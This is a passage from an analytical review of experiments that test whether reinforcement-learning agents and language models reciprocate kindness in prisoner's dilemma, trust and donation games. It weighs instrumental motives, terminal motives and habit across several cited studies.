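These results fit instrumental reciprocity much better than terminal reciprocity, but they don't rule out habit. The Q-learner that estimated helping at 10 and refusing at 8.6 would go on helping even if the experimenter stopped its learning and made tomorrow's help worthless. It would still choose the action with the higher expected score, but it would be acting out of habit, because its cached estimates would be out of date.

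One of Weis and colleagues' training methods would allow a more precise test. Their agent has a model that predicts both players' moves and its own rewards. Before acting, it uses the model to simulate how the game might continue, and then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

p(action) × exp(β × estimated reward)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the action based on past play, and β sets how much the simulated rewards count. The factor p resembles habit, while the reward factor resembles calculation. Training repeatedly copies the agent's improved behaviour back into the model, so help that began as calculation can become part of p.

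An experimenter could freeze the model and shorten the simulations to a single round, which would remove every future reward from the estimate. If the agent stopped helping, its help had depended on simulated future rewards. If it continued, p would be strong enough to outweigh the immediate gain from refusing, and the experimenter could measure its strength by increasing that gain until the agent stopped helping.

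## What changes when other players' conduct or payoffs enter the reward?

An agent trained only on its own payoff has reason to return help only when doing so raises that payoff. Programmers who want more reciprocity can reward an agent based on how it responds to its partner's conduct, give agents a share of each other's payoffs, or penalise an agent for breaking a moral rule. Each method has produced agents that cooperate where own-payoff learners defect. Such an agent may lower its game payoff by returning help and still maximise its reward, so the sacrifice doesn't show whether it values returning help for its own sake.

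### A penalty for failing to match

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" had an own-payoff reward. "Imitators" received their own payoff plus a reciprocity reward based on

−(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

An agent's niceness is a running total of how much its actions helped or harmed the other agent, with older actions counting for less. The imitator's penalty is the square of the gap between the two agents' niceness, so it loses as much by being too kind as by being too unkind. Suppose Alan has helped three times and Beth, the imitator, has helped twice. Ignoring the fading of older actions, her penalty is 1. If she helped once more, it would fall to 0, and if she helped twice more, it would be 1 again.

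The researchers measured niceness in two ways. One was a handwritten measure, such as a count of how often an agent had cleaned a river. The other was a neural network that learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future reward. They then applied the same estimates to the imitator's own actions, which makes sense only if both players benefit from the same things. In the coin game, the network gave an average value of −0.35 to taking a coin of the other player's colour and almost exactly zero to everything else, so imitators there mainly took the innovator's coins when the innovator took theirs, and left them alone otherwise.

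In the coin game, pairs that included an imitator earned more than pairs of learners rewarded only for their own payoffs. But they did worse than an earlier program that cooperated almost perfectly by switching between ready-made cooperative and selfish policies. Eccles and colleagues think the abrupt switch gave the partner a clearer signal to learn from.

In larger games, one innovator played with four imitators. In Cleanup, where apples again depend on a clean river, the innovator periodically went to clean it, and several imitators followed. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. Learners rewarded only for their own payoff stripped the area so early that the average apple was picked a tenth of the way through the game, compared with halfway if they had picked steadily. Groups with imitators also stripped the area early in training, but then recovered.

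The innovators cooperated only because others imitated them. When the researchers put several copies of a trained Cleanup innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning, the copies soon cleaned less. Their cooperation was therefore instrumental, or at least would last through further training only if they kept gaining from it. The imitators are harder to classify, because they are rewarded for matching the innovators even when doing so brings them no apples.

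### An account of favours

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built agents called Reciprocators that keep a running account with each partner. The account depends on influence, which is how much an action raises or lowers the other player's expected return compared with what the actor usually does. The balance is the partner's total influence on the Reciprocator minus the Reciprocator's total influence on the partner. On top of its own payoff, the Reciprocator receives a reward proportional to

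balance × its influence on the partner in this round

When the balance is positive, the Reciprocator owes the other player a favour, so it gets a reward for helping them and a penalty for harming them. When the balance is negative, it gets a reward for harming them.

Suppose Alan and Beth each help half the time, and count only immediate payoffs. If Alan helps, Beth gets 3 instead of the 1.5 she could expect, so his influence on her is 1.5. If she has not yet had a chance to act, the balance is also 1.5. Helping him now would also have an influence of 1.5, so it would add 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to her reward and bring the balance to zero, while refusing would subtract 2.25. The difference of 4.5 is much larger than the 1 she gives up by helping.

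Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, it averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03, both close to the payoff for full cooperation. The Reciprocator was also hard to exploit. An agent trained in advance to manipulate learners earned −0.65 against an ordinary learner, which got −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, the same agent earned −0.98 and the Reciprocator −1.06. In the coin game, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, while LOLA agents that had to estimate their partner's policy earned about 2.

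But in games against an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rose and fell repeatedly during training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the partner becoming predictable. Once the ordinary learner cooperates nearly every time, its help is little better than expected and hardly affects the balance. If Alan helps 95% of the time, for example, another day's help has an influence of only 0.15. Returning it adds 0.225 to Beth's reward and refusing subtracts 0.225, but helping lowers her own payoff by 1, so she does better to refuse. She exploits him, which puts her in his debt, and he starts to defect more often. His conduct becomes less predictable, the balance matters to her reward again, and she returns to cooperating.

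The reciprocity reward had a weight of 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the coin game, and Beth's numbers are based on a weight of 1. A higher weight would delay her defection, but no weight would prevent it if Alan's help became completely predictable and she owed him nothing.

This reward therefore encourages an agent to reciprocate surprising conduct. Rabin's measure can rate a neighbour who has helped every day for years as kind as ever, because he could still have refused. The influence measure rates him as less kind as people come to rely on his help, until his kindness reaches zero, although a terminal reciprocator would not normally exploit a friend for being dependable.

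Zhou and colleagues designed the reward for an instrumental purpose, to change how partners learn, and they say that it does not explicitly encourage cooperation for its own sake. But the reward doesn't depend on achieving that purpose. A Reciprocator earns it for returning a favour even if the partner has stopped learning.

### Help as evidence of shared payoffs

An agent can also learn reciprocity without any reward for reciprocating. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents random shares in each other's payoffs and left them unsure what those shares were.

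At the start of each training game, the program divides the agents into groups at random. An agent alone in its group receives only its own payoff as reward. Agents in the same group each receive a random mixture of their own payoff and those of the other members. Each agent sees a noisy version of the weights in these mixtures, along with the noise level. One agent may therefore have almost exact information about the weights while its partner has very little.

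The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator got −2 and the defector 4. This is a donation game with c = 2 and b = 4. Each round had a 0.1 chance of being the last, so δ was 0.9, well above the c/b threshold of 1/2.

For the tests, Baker removed all reward sharing and told the agents so without noise. Comparison agents trained only on their own payoffs always defected. Agents trained with random shares cooperated with copies of themselves. They also defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had not learned to cooperate with everyone.

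The training gives such an agent a reason to return help even in a single round. Suppose Beth's reward is a fraction s of Alan's payoff plus 1 − s of her own. Helping him raises his payoff by 4 and lowers hers by 2, so it changes her reward by 4s − 2(1 − s), which is positive if s is above 1/3. She doesn't know s, but she knows that half of all pairs share payoffs and that s averages 1/2 among those pairs. Suppose also that Alan knows whether they share payoffs, and helps 80% of the time if they do and 20% of the time if they don't.

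| | Chance that they share | Beth's expected s | Effect of helping on her expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan helped | 80% | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Alan refused | 20% | 0.1 | −1.4 |

Beth should copy Alan's move because his help is evidence that his payoff is partly hers. She does not expect to interact with him again and has no wish to repay him. In Levine's model, a favour is also evidence, but of the giver's character.

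Baker's control experiments support this explanation. When both players saw the same noisy information, neither could learn anything about the shares from the other's conduct, and the agents learned to always defect. When they saw different information but were always equally uncertain, they learned to cooperate but often kept cooperating with a partner who never did. Reciprocity never appeared in a version where teammates shared payoffs almost equally and nobody was uncertain. But uncertainty made no important difference in Cleanup and Harvest. Random sharing alone raised the group's total reward there, which may reflect ordinary generosity more than reciprocity.

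Two further tests used groups of three, in which two agents played each round and the third could watch. In the hold-out test, a trained agent watched until the final round, then played a fixed partner for the first time. More often than not, it cooperated with a partner that had always cooperated and defected against one that had always defected. Agents trained with an own-payoff reward, or with sharing but no uncertainty, never learned to do this.

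The agent was not repaying a favour, because the cooperative partner had done nothing for it. This is the earlier test with Carol, in which a strict terminal reciprocator refuses to help. Hidden payoff sharing can explain why the agent helps. Among three agents, if the program assigns them to groups at random, Beth initially has a 44% chance of sharing payoffs with Carol. If she learns that Carol and Alan share, this rises to 75%, because all three are probably together. If she learns that they don't, it falls to 20%. Carol's kindness to Alan during training was therefore a good reason for Beth to help Carol.

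In the prior-rapport test, the agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent. That partner then played a constant defector, and finally the first agent met both. The first agent cooperated more with its former partner than with the defector, by as much as 60% in some training runs, but far from reliably. The comparison doesn't isolate loyalty, because the defector also had a worse record. A better test would replace the defector with a stranger that had been just as cooperative towards others as the former partner.

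The agents may keep reciprocating after they learn that nobody shares because reciprocity brings future gains. At a δ of 0.9, a selfish agent does well to cooperate with a partner who reciprocates, and random sharing may only have helped the agents past the early stage of training, when nobody reciprocates. They may also be acting out of habit. They almost never had perfect information in training, so they may have kept treating help as a sign of shared payoffs after the noise was gone. Baker also reports that agents generally did better when told that they were uncertain, even with no sharing or noise. What they were told about their uncertainty still affected their conduct, as one would expect if they relied partly on inference.

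A terminal motive is also possible, but the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer that explanation. The agents could see the current round number but not the length of the game, so they never knew when they were in the last round.

### Penalties for breaking a rule

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave Q-learners rewards based on moral theories. Their "deontological" agent lost 5 points whenever it defected against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and received 0 otherwise. Its own payoff in the game didn't count. A utilitarian agent received the sum of both players' payoffs, and a "kindness" agent received 5 points for cooperating with anyone.

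In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents always cooperated with each other, and a selfish learner exploited all of them in every run. The deontological agent therefore behaved like an unconditional altruist, although its reward depends on what its partner has done. The rule penalises the agent for defecting after its partner cooperates, but after the partner defects, the agent gets 0 whichever move it makes. Its estimates for both moves in that case start at 0 and stay there, because it can always avoid later penalties by cooperating. The reward therefore doesn't favour either move against a partner who exploits it, and the agent probably keeps cooperating only because of how the program breaks ties.

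Tennant and colleagues also used the volunteer's dilemma, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and the stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. They trained new agents for each game, so the experiment shows that the same reward produces cooperation in all three games, but it does not show whether an agent can apply a rule learned in one game to another.

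In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b, a small language model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. They then tested the model on four other games with different payoffs and found that some of the moral conduct carried over.

*MoralReason* (2025) reasonably objects that the test games are so similar to the training game, and the training so long, that the results can't show that the model generalises. A model might learn to choose the move that looks like cooperation in a small payoff table without learning anything about repaying people.

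Tennant and colleagues also swapped the meanings of the two labels that the model had used for its moves in training, and its conduct changed. A model that had learned to return cooperation should have switched labels and kept returning it, so at least part of what this model learned seems to have been a response tied to the labels rather than a principle. This is the most direct evidence in these studies on whether an agent has learned one or the other.

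*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on example moves rather than with a reward. It calculated the best moves for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one in a prisoner's dilemma where players take turns, then fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. The calculation explicitly includes each player's motive, but the model could learn to reproduce the moves without acquiring that motive.

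### Valuing repayment or learning what earned reward

Suppose Beth's village fines anyone who fails to return a favour. At their last harvest, Alan can do nothing more for her, but she still returns his help because the fine is greater than 1. An observer who knew only about the harvests would take her for a terminal reciprocator. Now suppose there is no fine, but her parents praised her for returning favours when she was a child, and she came to care about returning them. She again helps Alan at the last harvest. Rewards can explain her help in both cases, though future harvests can't, but she helps in order to get something else only in the first case.

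A reciprocity reward could produce an agent like either of them. The agent's reciprocity is terminal relative to the game's payoffs if it gives up points it will never recover, but the same act may still be instrumental relative to the training reward. Measuring how much payoff the agent will give up in a last round doesn't separate the two. If an agent loses m for failing to match, it does best to return help whenever the cost c is less than m. The highest cost it accepts would then mostly reflect the size of the penalty the programmer chose.

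"Seeking reward" is a doubtful description of many trained agents. Eccles and colleagues' agents, and Zhou and colleagues' in the coin game, learn both to choose actions and to estimate future reward, but they use the estimates only for training. Once learning stops, the policy chooses actions without them. Unless there is evidence that the policy represents reward or the partner's welfare in some other way, the simplest explanation of its behavior is a cached habit.

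As in the devaluation test, the experimenter has to switch off learning before changing the situation. The Reciprocator's oscillation reveals little about its motive for this reason, since the agent was learning throughout. With the policy frozen, the three motives predict:

| Test with learning switched off | Values repaying | Seeks the training reward | Acts from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round, reciprocity reward still on | Helps | Helps | Helps |
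| Agent knows the reciprocity reward is off | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| The reward counts an act that no longer benefits anyone | Usually refuses | Performs it | Performs it |
| A new way to help, never used in training | Helps | Helps if it expects reward | Probably refuses |

A test with a known last round would show whether the reciprocity depends on future payoffs in the game, but it couldn't distinguish between these three motives. It would be hard to run in the coin game because Zhou and colleagues gave the time remaining to the networks that estimated rewards but not to the policy.

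Telling the agent that the reward is off works only if it understands the message. The experimenter could first use unrelated tasks to teach it that a certain signal cancels part of its reward, then introduce the signal into a game of returned favours. Teaching the signal in that game would train the agent to stop helping, which is the response the experimenter is testing for.

Cleanup is well suited to the third test. Eccles and colleagues' handwritten measure counts the waste an agent removes, whether or not anybody gets more apples. If the experimenter prevented apples from growing, and the agent could see this, an agent that cared about benefiting its partner would stop cleaning. An agent that sought the reward would continue as long as its partner did, and so would one with a habit of following its partner to the river. As in the case of the hail that ruined Alan's corn, an agent might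 also value the gesture of repayment, so the experimenter should offer another way to repay.

Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels on their language model, so it had to return cooperation in an unfamiliar way. This was a simple version of the last test. A stronger version would let the model repay a partner by sharing information or finishing a task, with no payoff table for it to recognise.

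A language model can also explain why it returned a favour, but training can affect the explanation as well as the move. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) compares a reward for moral moves with one for moral reasoning. For the reasoning reward, another language model scores the agent's stated reasons from 0 to 4, based partly on whether they fit an ethic of duty and support the chosen move. After such training, a model that returns help and cites duty may value repaying, or it may have learned to produce the combination of move and reasons that scored highest.

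## Do language models repay kindness when there is no future gain?

An experimenter can tell a language model that a round is the last one, which most of the reinforcement learners described earlier could not represent. But a language model's training data usually includes text about the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat, and the experimenter's instructions often give the model a goal. Most recent models defect in single-round games, but under prompts that tell them to maximise their own score.

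### Shortening the future

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. Before each move, the prompt gave the model the payoffs, its history with that opponent and the chance that the match would end after the round. It also instructed the model to maximise its total score and to give its reasoning before its move.

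The table shows how often two of the models cooperated:

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The first two conditions meet this requirement, but the third, with a δ of 0.25, does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore behaved roughly as a selfish player should.

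GPT-4o mini's overall cooperation rate is misleading because it makes the model seem kinder as future rounds become less likely. When three matches in four end after the first round, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the partner has done anything to repay. A model that usually opens by cooperating and retaliates later will appear more cooperative simply because its matches are shorter. The overall rate hardly changed between the 10% and 25% conditions, although the model became somewhat more willing to return to cooperation after a defection.

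Payne and Alloui-Cros overstate GPT-4o mini's cooperation in the 75% condition when they call it unconditional. The model always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, but it retaliated in five of the six cases where a partner had exploited it and the match continued. At a δ of 0.25, returning cooperation is worthwhile, even against grim trigger, only if the model puts a weight λ of at least 0.36 on its partner's payoff. It may have given its partner's payoff that much weight, or it may have followed a habit or misjudged the odds. Six cases are very few, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once.

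The longer matches provide better evidence about how the models treat a partner who has just been kind. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini both cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation. If they had defected while the partner cooperated, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in the next round only 20% of the time and GPT-4o mini 33%. The partner had just cooperated in both situations, so its kindness alone can't explain the difference. The models may have defected again to protect themselves, because a tit-for-tat player who has just been exploited will defect next.

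### Two ways to describe a single round

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six language models in an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had run on people. Some games had a stated chance δ of continuing after each round, and others had a fixed length that the players knew. Four of the models date from 2024 (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) and two from early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1).

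| Game | People cooperated | Models cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| One round, described as δ = 0 | 9% | 33% |
| One round, described as a fixed length | 10% | 16% |
| Two rounds on average, δ = 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10% | 21% |
| Four rounds on average, δ = 0.75 | 38% | 38% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 24% |

The first two rows describe the same game. People treated them alike, while the models cooperated twice as often when the description mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero.

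Almost the whole gap comes from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time when the single round was described as a game of fixed length and 100% of the time when it was described as a game with δ = 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 25% to 62.5%. The other four models averaged about 9% under both descriptions. Each model's single-round percentage is based on only 32 choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's change from 12 cooperative choices to 32 is unlikely to be due to chance.

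Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation in the δ = 0 games probably doesn't show that it valued cooperation for its own sake. A model that did should also have cooperated in the fixed-length games, since neither description offers any future gain. The mention of continuing in the δ = 0 games seems to have prompted a response that usually goes with repeated games. The prompts also told each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, so some of its choices may have been guesses about what a student would do.

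Without the Claude models, cooperation averaged 9% at a δ of 0, 20% at 0.5 and 14% at 0.75. It seems to have depended on whether there could be future rounds, but not much on how long the game was likely to last. The fixed-length games would be better for detecting reputation building, but averages over two or four rounds do not show whether cooperation fell in the last round.

### Newer models and the selfish threshold

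*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all from 2025. It also tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024. In single rounds, the 2025 models defected in every game, most often 100% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the fourth.

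The models earned considerably more when games were repeated. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07 in single rounds and 0.59 when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Tewolde and colleagues also tried chances of 70% and 90% in the prisoner's dilemma, and the models' cooperation hardly changed.

Cooperating equally often at all three values of δ doesn't show that the models cooperate without thinking about future payoffs. Cooperating in this prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so the selfish threshold is 0.5, and all three values are above it. A selfish player who correctly calculated future payoffs could therefore cooperate equally often at each of them.

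| Experiment | δ that selfish players need | Values of δ tested | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 0.50 | 0.90, 0.75, 0.25 | Collapsed at 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for GPT-4o mini |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.50, 0 | Little change on average |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | Little change |

Testing the 2025 models at values between 0 and 0.5 would be more informative. If they kept cooperating at 0.3, they would be following a rule such as "cooperate if we might meet again" rather than calculating the value of future rounds. If their cooperation collapsed just below 0.5, they would be responding to that value.

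Even a sharp collapse in cooperation would leave the models' own motives uncertain, because the prompts told them to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues gave that instruction because they wanted to know which arrangements allow selfish agents to cooperate, and they note that the games are dilemmas only if the points represent everything an agent cares about. A model that obeys the prompt will defect in a single round whatever it would otherwise have valued. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can arrive at instrumental reciprocity, but it can't show that the model lacks terminal reciprocity.

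The same instruction affects how we should interpret GPT-4o's cooperation in single rounds. Its reasoning sometimes included the fact that one move was always better for its own score, but it then randomised its move to "stay unpredictable", which looks more like confusion than kindness.

### Helping strangers who have helped others

Tewolde and colleagues also tested indirect reciprocity. Players met a new partner in each round and read what that partner had done in recent rounds. Cooperation was much lower than with a fixed partner. The average score was 0.32 when players saw only their partner's record, and 0.23 when they could also see the records of the players that partner had faced.

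Models cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no record yet. The cooperative players had mostly helped someone else, so this need not be ingratitude. They are like Carol, who helped others but never Beth, and even a strict terminal reciprocator in Beth's place would owe Carol nothing. Players also lacked records only in the first round, and models may have cooperated less with everyone in later rounds as they encountered more defections. Models did respond differently to different records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against players who had just defected.

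Players in these reputation games cooperated more when δ was lower, which Tewolde and colleagues call counterintuitive. Players motivated by future payoffs would be expected to cooperate less. Part of the reason may be that first rounds, when players have no bad records, make up a larger share of shorter games.

Gossip worked far better than bare records for Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Their agents played a donation game in which no two agents met more than once, so nobody could repay a favour directly. After each encounter, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones. The prompts described the agents as self-interested, and a discount factor of 0.99 gave the future nearly full weight. In games with no fixed end, the agents helped this often:

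| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Most of these models, all but one from 2025, helped only when others could hear about it, as selfish villagers would. Only GPT-4o mini and, occasionally, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped strangers when nobody else would know. Cooperation also generally increased with the discount factor, especially among the models that Zhu and colleagues classify as reasoning models.

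Agents that read a public message also learn which conduct the community approves of. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0 and did not tell the agents what the numbers meant, cooperation fell sharply. The models could therefore have been following the community's standards without calculating what their reputation was worth. But the reasoning models mostly defected in games with a known number of rounds, even though the same kind of gossip circulated, which counts against this explanation for them. Some chat models still cooperated at high rates in those games, so the messages may have influenced them more than the prospect of future gain did.

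### What reasoning changes

According to Tewolde and colleagues, earlier work found that reasoning models cooperate less than other models in social dilemmas. Zheng and colleagues' results fit that finding for models from 2024 and early 2025. In games fixed at one round, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated, whereas GPT-4o cooperated 22% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 12.5%.

Among newer models, reasoning makes almost no difference in single rounds because models without it defect too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by earlier reasoning models. In repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. In Zhu and colleagues' open-ended game, DeepSeek-V3.1 never helped without gossip and nearly always helped with it, whether its reasoning was on or off.

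Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models respond more closely to incentives, so they cooperate more when it benefits them and less when it doesn't. I find this more convincing than the claim that reasoning makes models selfish, because the prompts had already made them selfish, and a model that reasons well should be better at doing what the prompt asks. An experimenter testing whether reasoning weakens a wish to repay would have to not specify a goal in the prompt.

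### Repaying trust once

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, left the goal open in one version of their trust games. They tested the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, so their findings describe a much older generation of models. The sender and receiver each started with 12 points. The sender could pass 0, 4, 8 or 12 points to the receiver, who got triple that amount and could then return any amount.

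In a single encounter, the chatbots returned between 23% and 32% of the points the receiver held, while people returned 17%. Senders passed about half their points on average. If a sender passes 6 points, the receiver holds 30, so a typical person would return about 5 and leave the sender slightly worse off. The chatbots would return roughly 7 to 10.

This is weak evidence of terminal reciprocity, even though nobody could gain anything later. Each chatbot played both roles in 30 games within a single query, so it was writing a series of imaginary exchanges and had no other player to repay. Its generous returns may only reflect how such stories usually go. The human comparison group was also unusual, consisting of 82 women from an experiment on testosterone.

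Ou and colleagues also asked the chatbots to play selfish or unselfish characters. As selfish receivers, Claude returned nothing, ChatGPT-4 returned 7% and Bard returned 17%. As unselfish receivers, they returned 37% to 50%. The choice of character had about 2 to 2.5 times as large an effect on the amounts sent and returned as the choice of chatbot did. A few words in the prompt could therefore outweigh any inclinations the developers had trained into the chatbots.

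The repeated version, with six rounds against the same partner, gives some evidence of what the returns depended on. When a sender passed on a share 10 percentage points larger, people raised the share they returned by about 3 points, Claude by 1 point and Bard by 0.3, while ChatGPT-4 showed no clear change. A receiver who always returns the same share of what she holds is following a sharing rule and need not care how much the sender trusted her. People also doubled the share they returned in the first round, from 17% to 34%, when they knew they would keep the same partner. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, but Claude and Bard returned only 17% to 21%, less than in a single encounter. The chatbots' returns therefore depended little on past kindness, and the prospect of future gain did not reliably raise them.

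A control for plain altruism would help explain why the chatbots returned points. Ou and colleagues used a dictator game, but only to sort the human subjects into more and less generous groups for comparison with the selfish and unselfish characters. Following Cox's method, an experimenter could give a model 30 points and its partner 6, without any earlier decision by the partner, and ask the model how much it wants to give. Only points the model returned in the original game beyond that amount could count as repayment.

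One of Tewolde and colleagues' four games, a trust game, gives some evidence about 2025 models. The second player chose whether to share before learning whether the first player had trusted her. If he had, sharing left both with 10 points, while keeping everything gave her 20 and him nothing. The 2025 models nearly always kept everything. But sharing meant giving up 10 points to give the partner 10, which is worthwhile only at a λ of 1 or more, so even someone who cared half as much about her partner as about herself would have kept the points. The second player also did not yet know of any kindness to repay, and the models were again prompted to maximise their points.

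Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, showed 20 models five earlier exchanges and asked what share the next receiver would return. They used each prediction to generate five new imaginary exchanges, showed these to the model, and repeated the process until its predictions settled. In principle, this reveals what the model expects before it has any evidence. The predictions of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast settled below 37%, the average share that people return across many experiments. These two models therefore expected people to be less trustworthy than people are, but this does not mean that the models would return less themselves.

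Yan and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to act as the receiver after seeing one earlier exchange. A formula that combined the model's general expectations with that exchange predicted its returns fairly well (correlation 0.82). GPT-4.1 may therefore return roughly what it predicts receivers usually return. Following such a convention requires neither gratitude nor hope of gain. But the formula did almost as well when data about people replaced the model's own expectations, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-4.1 in particular.

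### How reading about people changes giving

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed what models expect from people and then measured how much the models gave. They trained copies of the 2025 model Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 invented news articles, research papers and other documents describing why people use AI chatbots. Most users wanted to help others in one set of documents and to exploit them in another. The sets covered the same tasks and settings but differed in users' main motive.

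The trained copies then played the sender in a trust game. They started with $10, the game tripled whatever they sent, and the other player decided how much to return. In some versions, they first read about ten exchanges between that player and other people. In others, a random device decided how much to return instead of the other player, who still kept the rest.

| Who decides what to return, and the record | Model trained on helpful users sent | Model trained on exploitative users sent |
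|---|---|---|
| Person with a generous record | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI chatbot user with a generous record | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Device with a generous record | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person with an exploitative record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Device with an exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The two exploitative records listed the same returns, so a sender who wanted only money and thought both records predicted the next return equally well would have sent the same amount in both cases. But the copy trained on exploitative users sent 90 times as much when a device made the decision. This resembles Blount's finding that people reject an unfair offer less often when it comes from a random draw.

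One possible explanation is something like a wish to withhold money from a person who behaved badly. The person had exploited others, not the model, so this would be a response to character rather than retaliation. A simpler explanation is that a person's record indicates how they will act next time, while a random device's record may just reflect bad luck.

However, expected gain does not fully explain how much the copies sent. Kumar and colleagues asked the copies separately how much they would get back if they sent the full $10 to a chatbot user with a generous record. Both predicted about $15, which would have made sending everything profitable, but one copy sent $8.60 and the other only $3.70. Either the second copy was averse to giving such users money even at a profit, or its forecast was largely unrelated to its choice.

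Kumar and colleagues also ran a dictator version, in which the game tripled the gift but the other player could return nothing. On average, the copy trained on helpful users gave more to a chatbot user than the other copy did, although the second copy's gifts varied a lot between training runs. Training had apparently changed generosity as well as expectations, so the larger amounts the first copy sent in the trust game may have been partly gifts.

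Some of these results held for a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Its copy trained on exploitative users also sent more to an exploitative device ($3.50) than to an exploitative person ($1.50). But the copy trained on helpful users sent the device $6.50, so OLMo did not show the reversal between the two copies in the last row of the table.

Kumar and colleagues found that the models' beliefs about users changed even when documents about exploitative users made up just 1% of the training text. A model's apparent goodwill may therefore reflect its training text about people in general, and fine-tuning can change that goodwill without any reward for moral conduct. These experiments do not measure repayment, because the model always moved first and never received a favour.

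### Do the models' reasons reveal their motives?

Language models can write down their reasons before they act, so researchers can study their stated motives directly. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 such explanations and had two other language models classify a tenth of them. About 95% of the classified explanations from Google's Gemini models mentioned the length of the match, as did about 76% of those from OpenAI's models. These percentages include two older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

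The best single piece of evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash's payoff calculations influenced its moves comes from an error. In the condition where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, the model once wrote that it expected four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33. It explained that cooperation would earn more over a match of that length, and it cooperated. Its reasoning was sound given the error. If δ had been 0.75, cooperating throughout against grim trigger would have earned 12 points and defecting 8. At the actual δ of 0.25, cooperating earns 4 and defecting 5.33. Of the 146 classified explanations in this condition that mentioned the horizon, this was the only one followed by cooperation.

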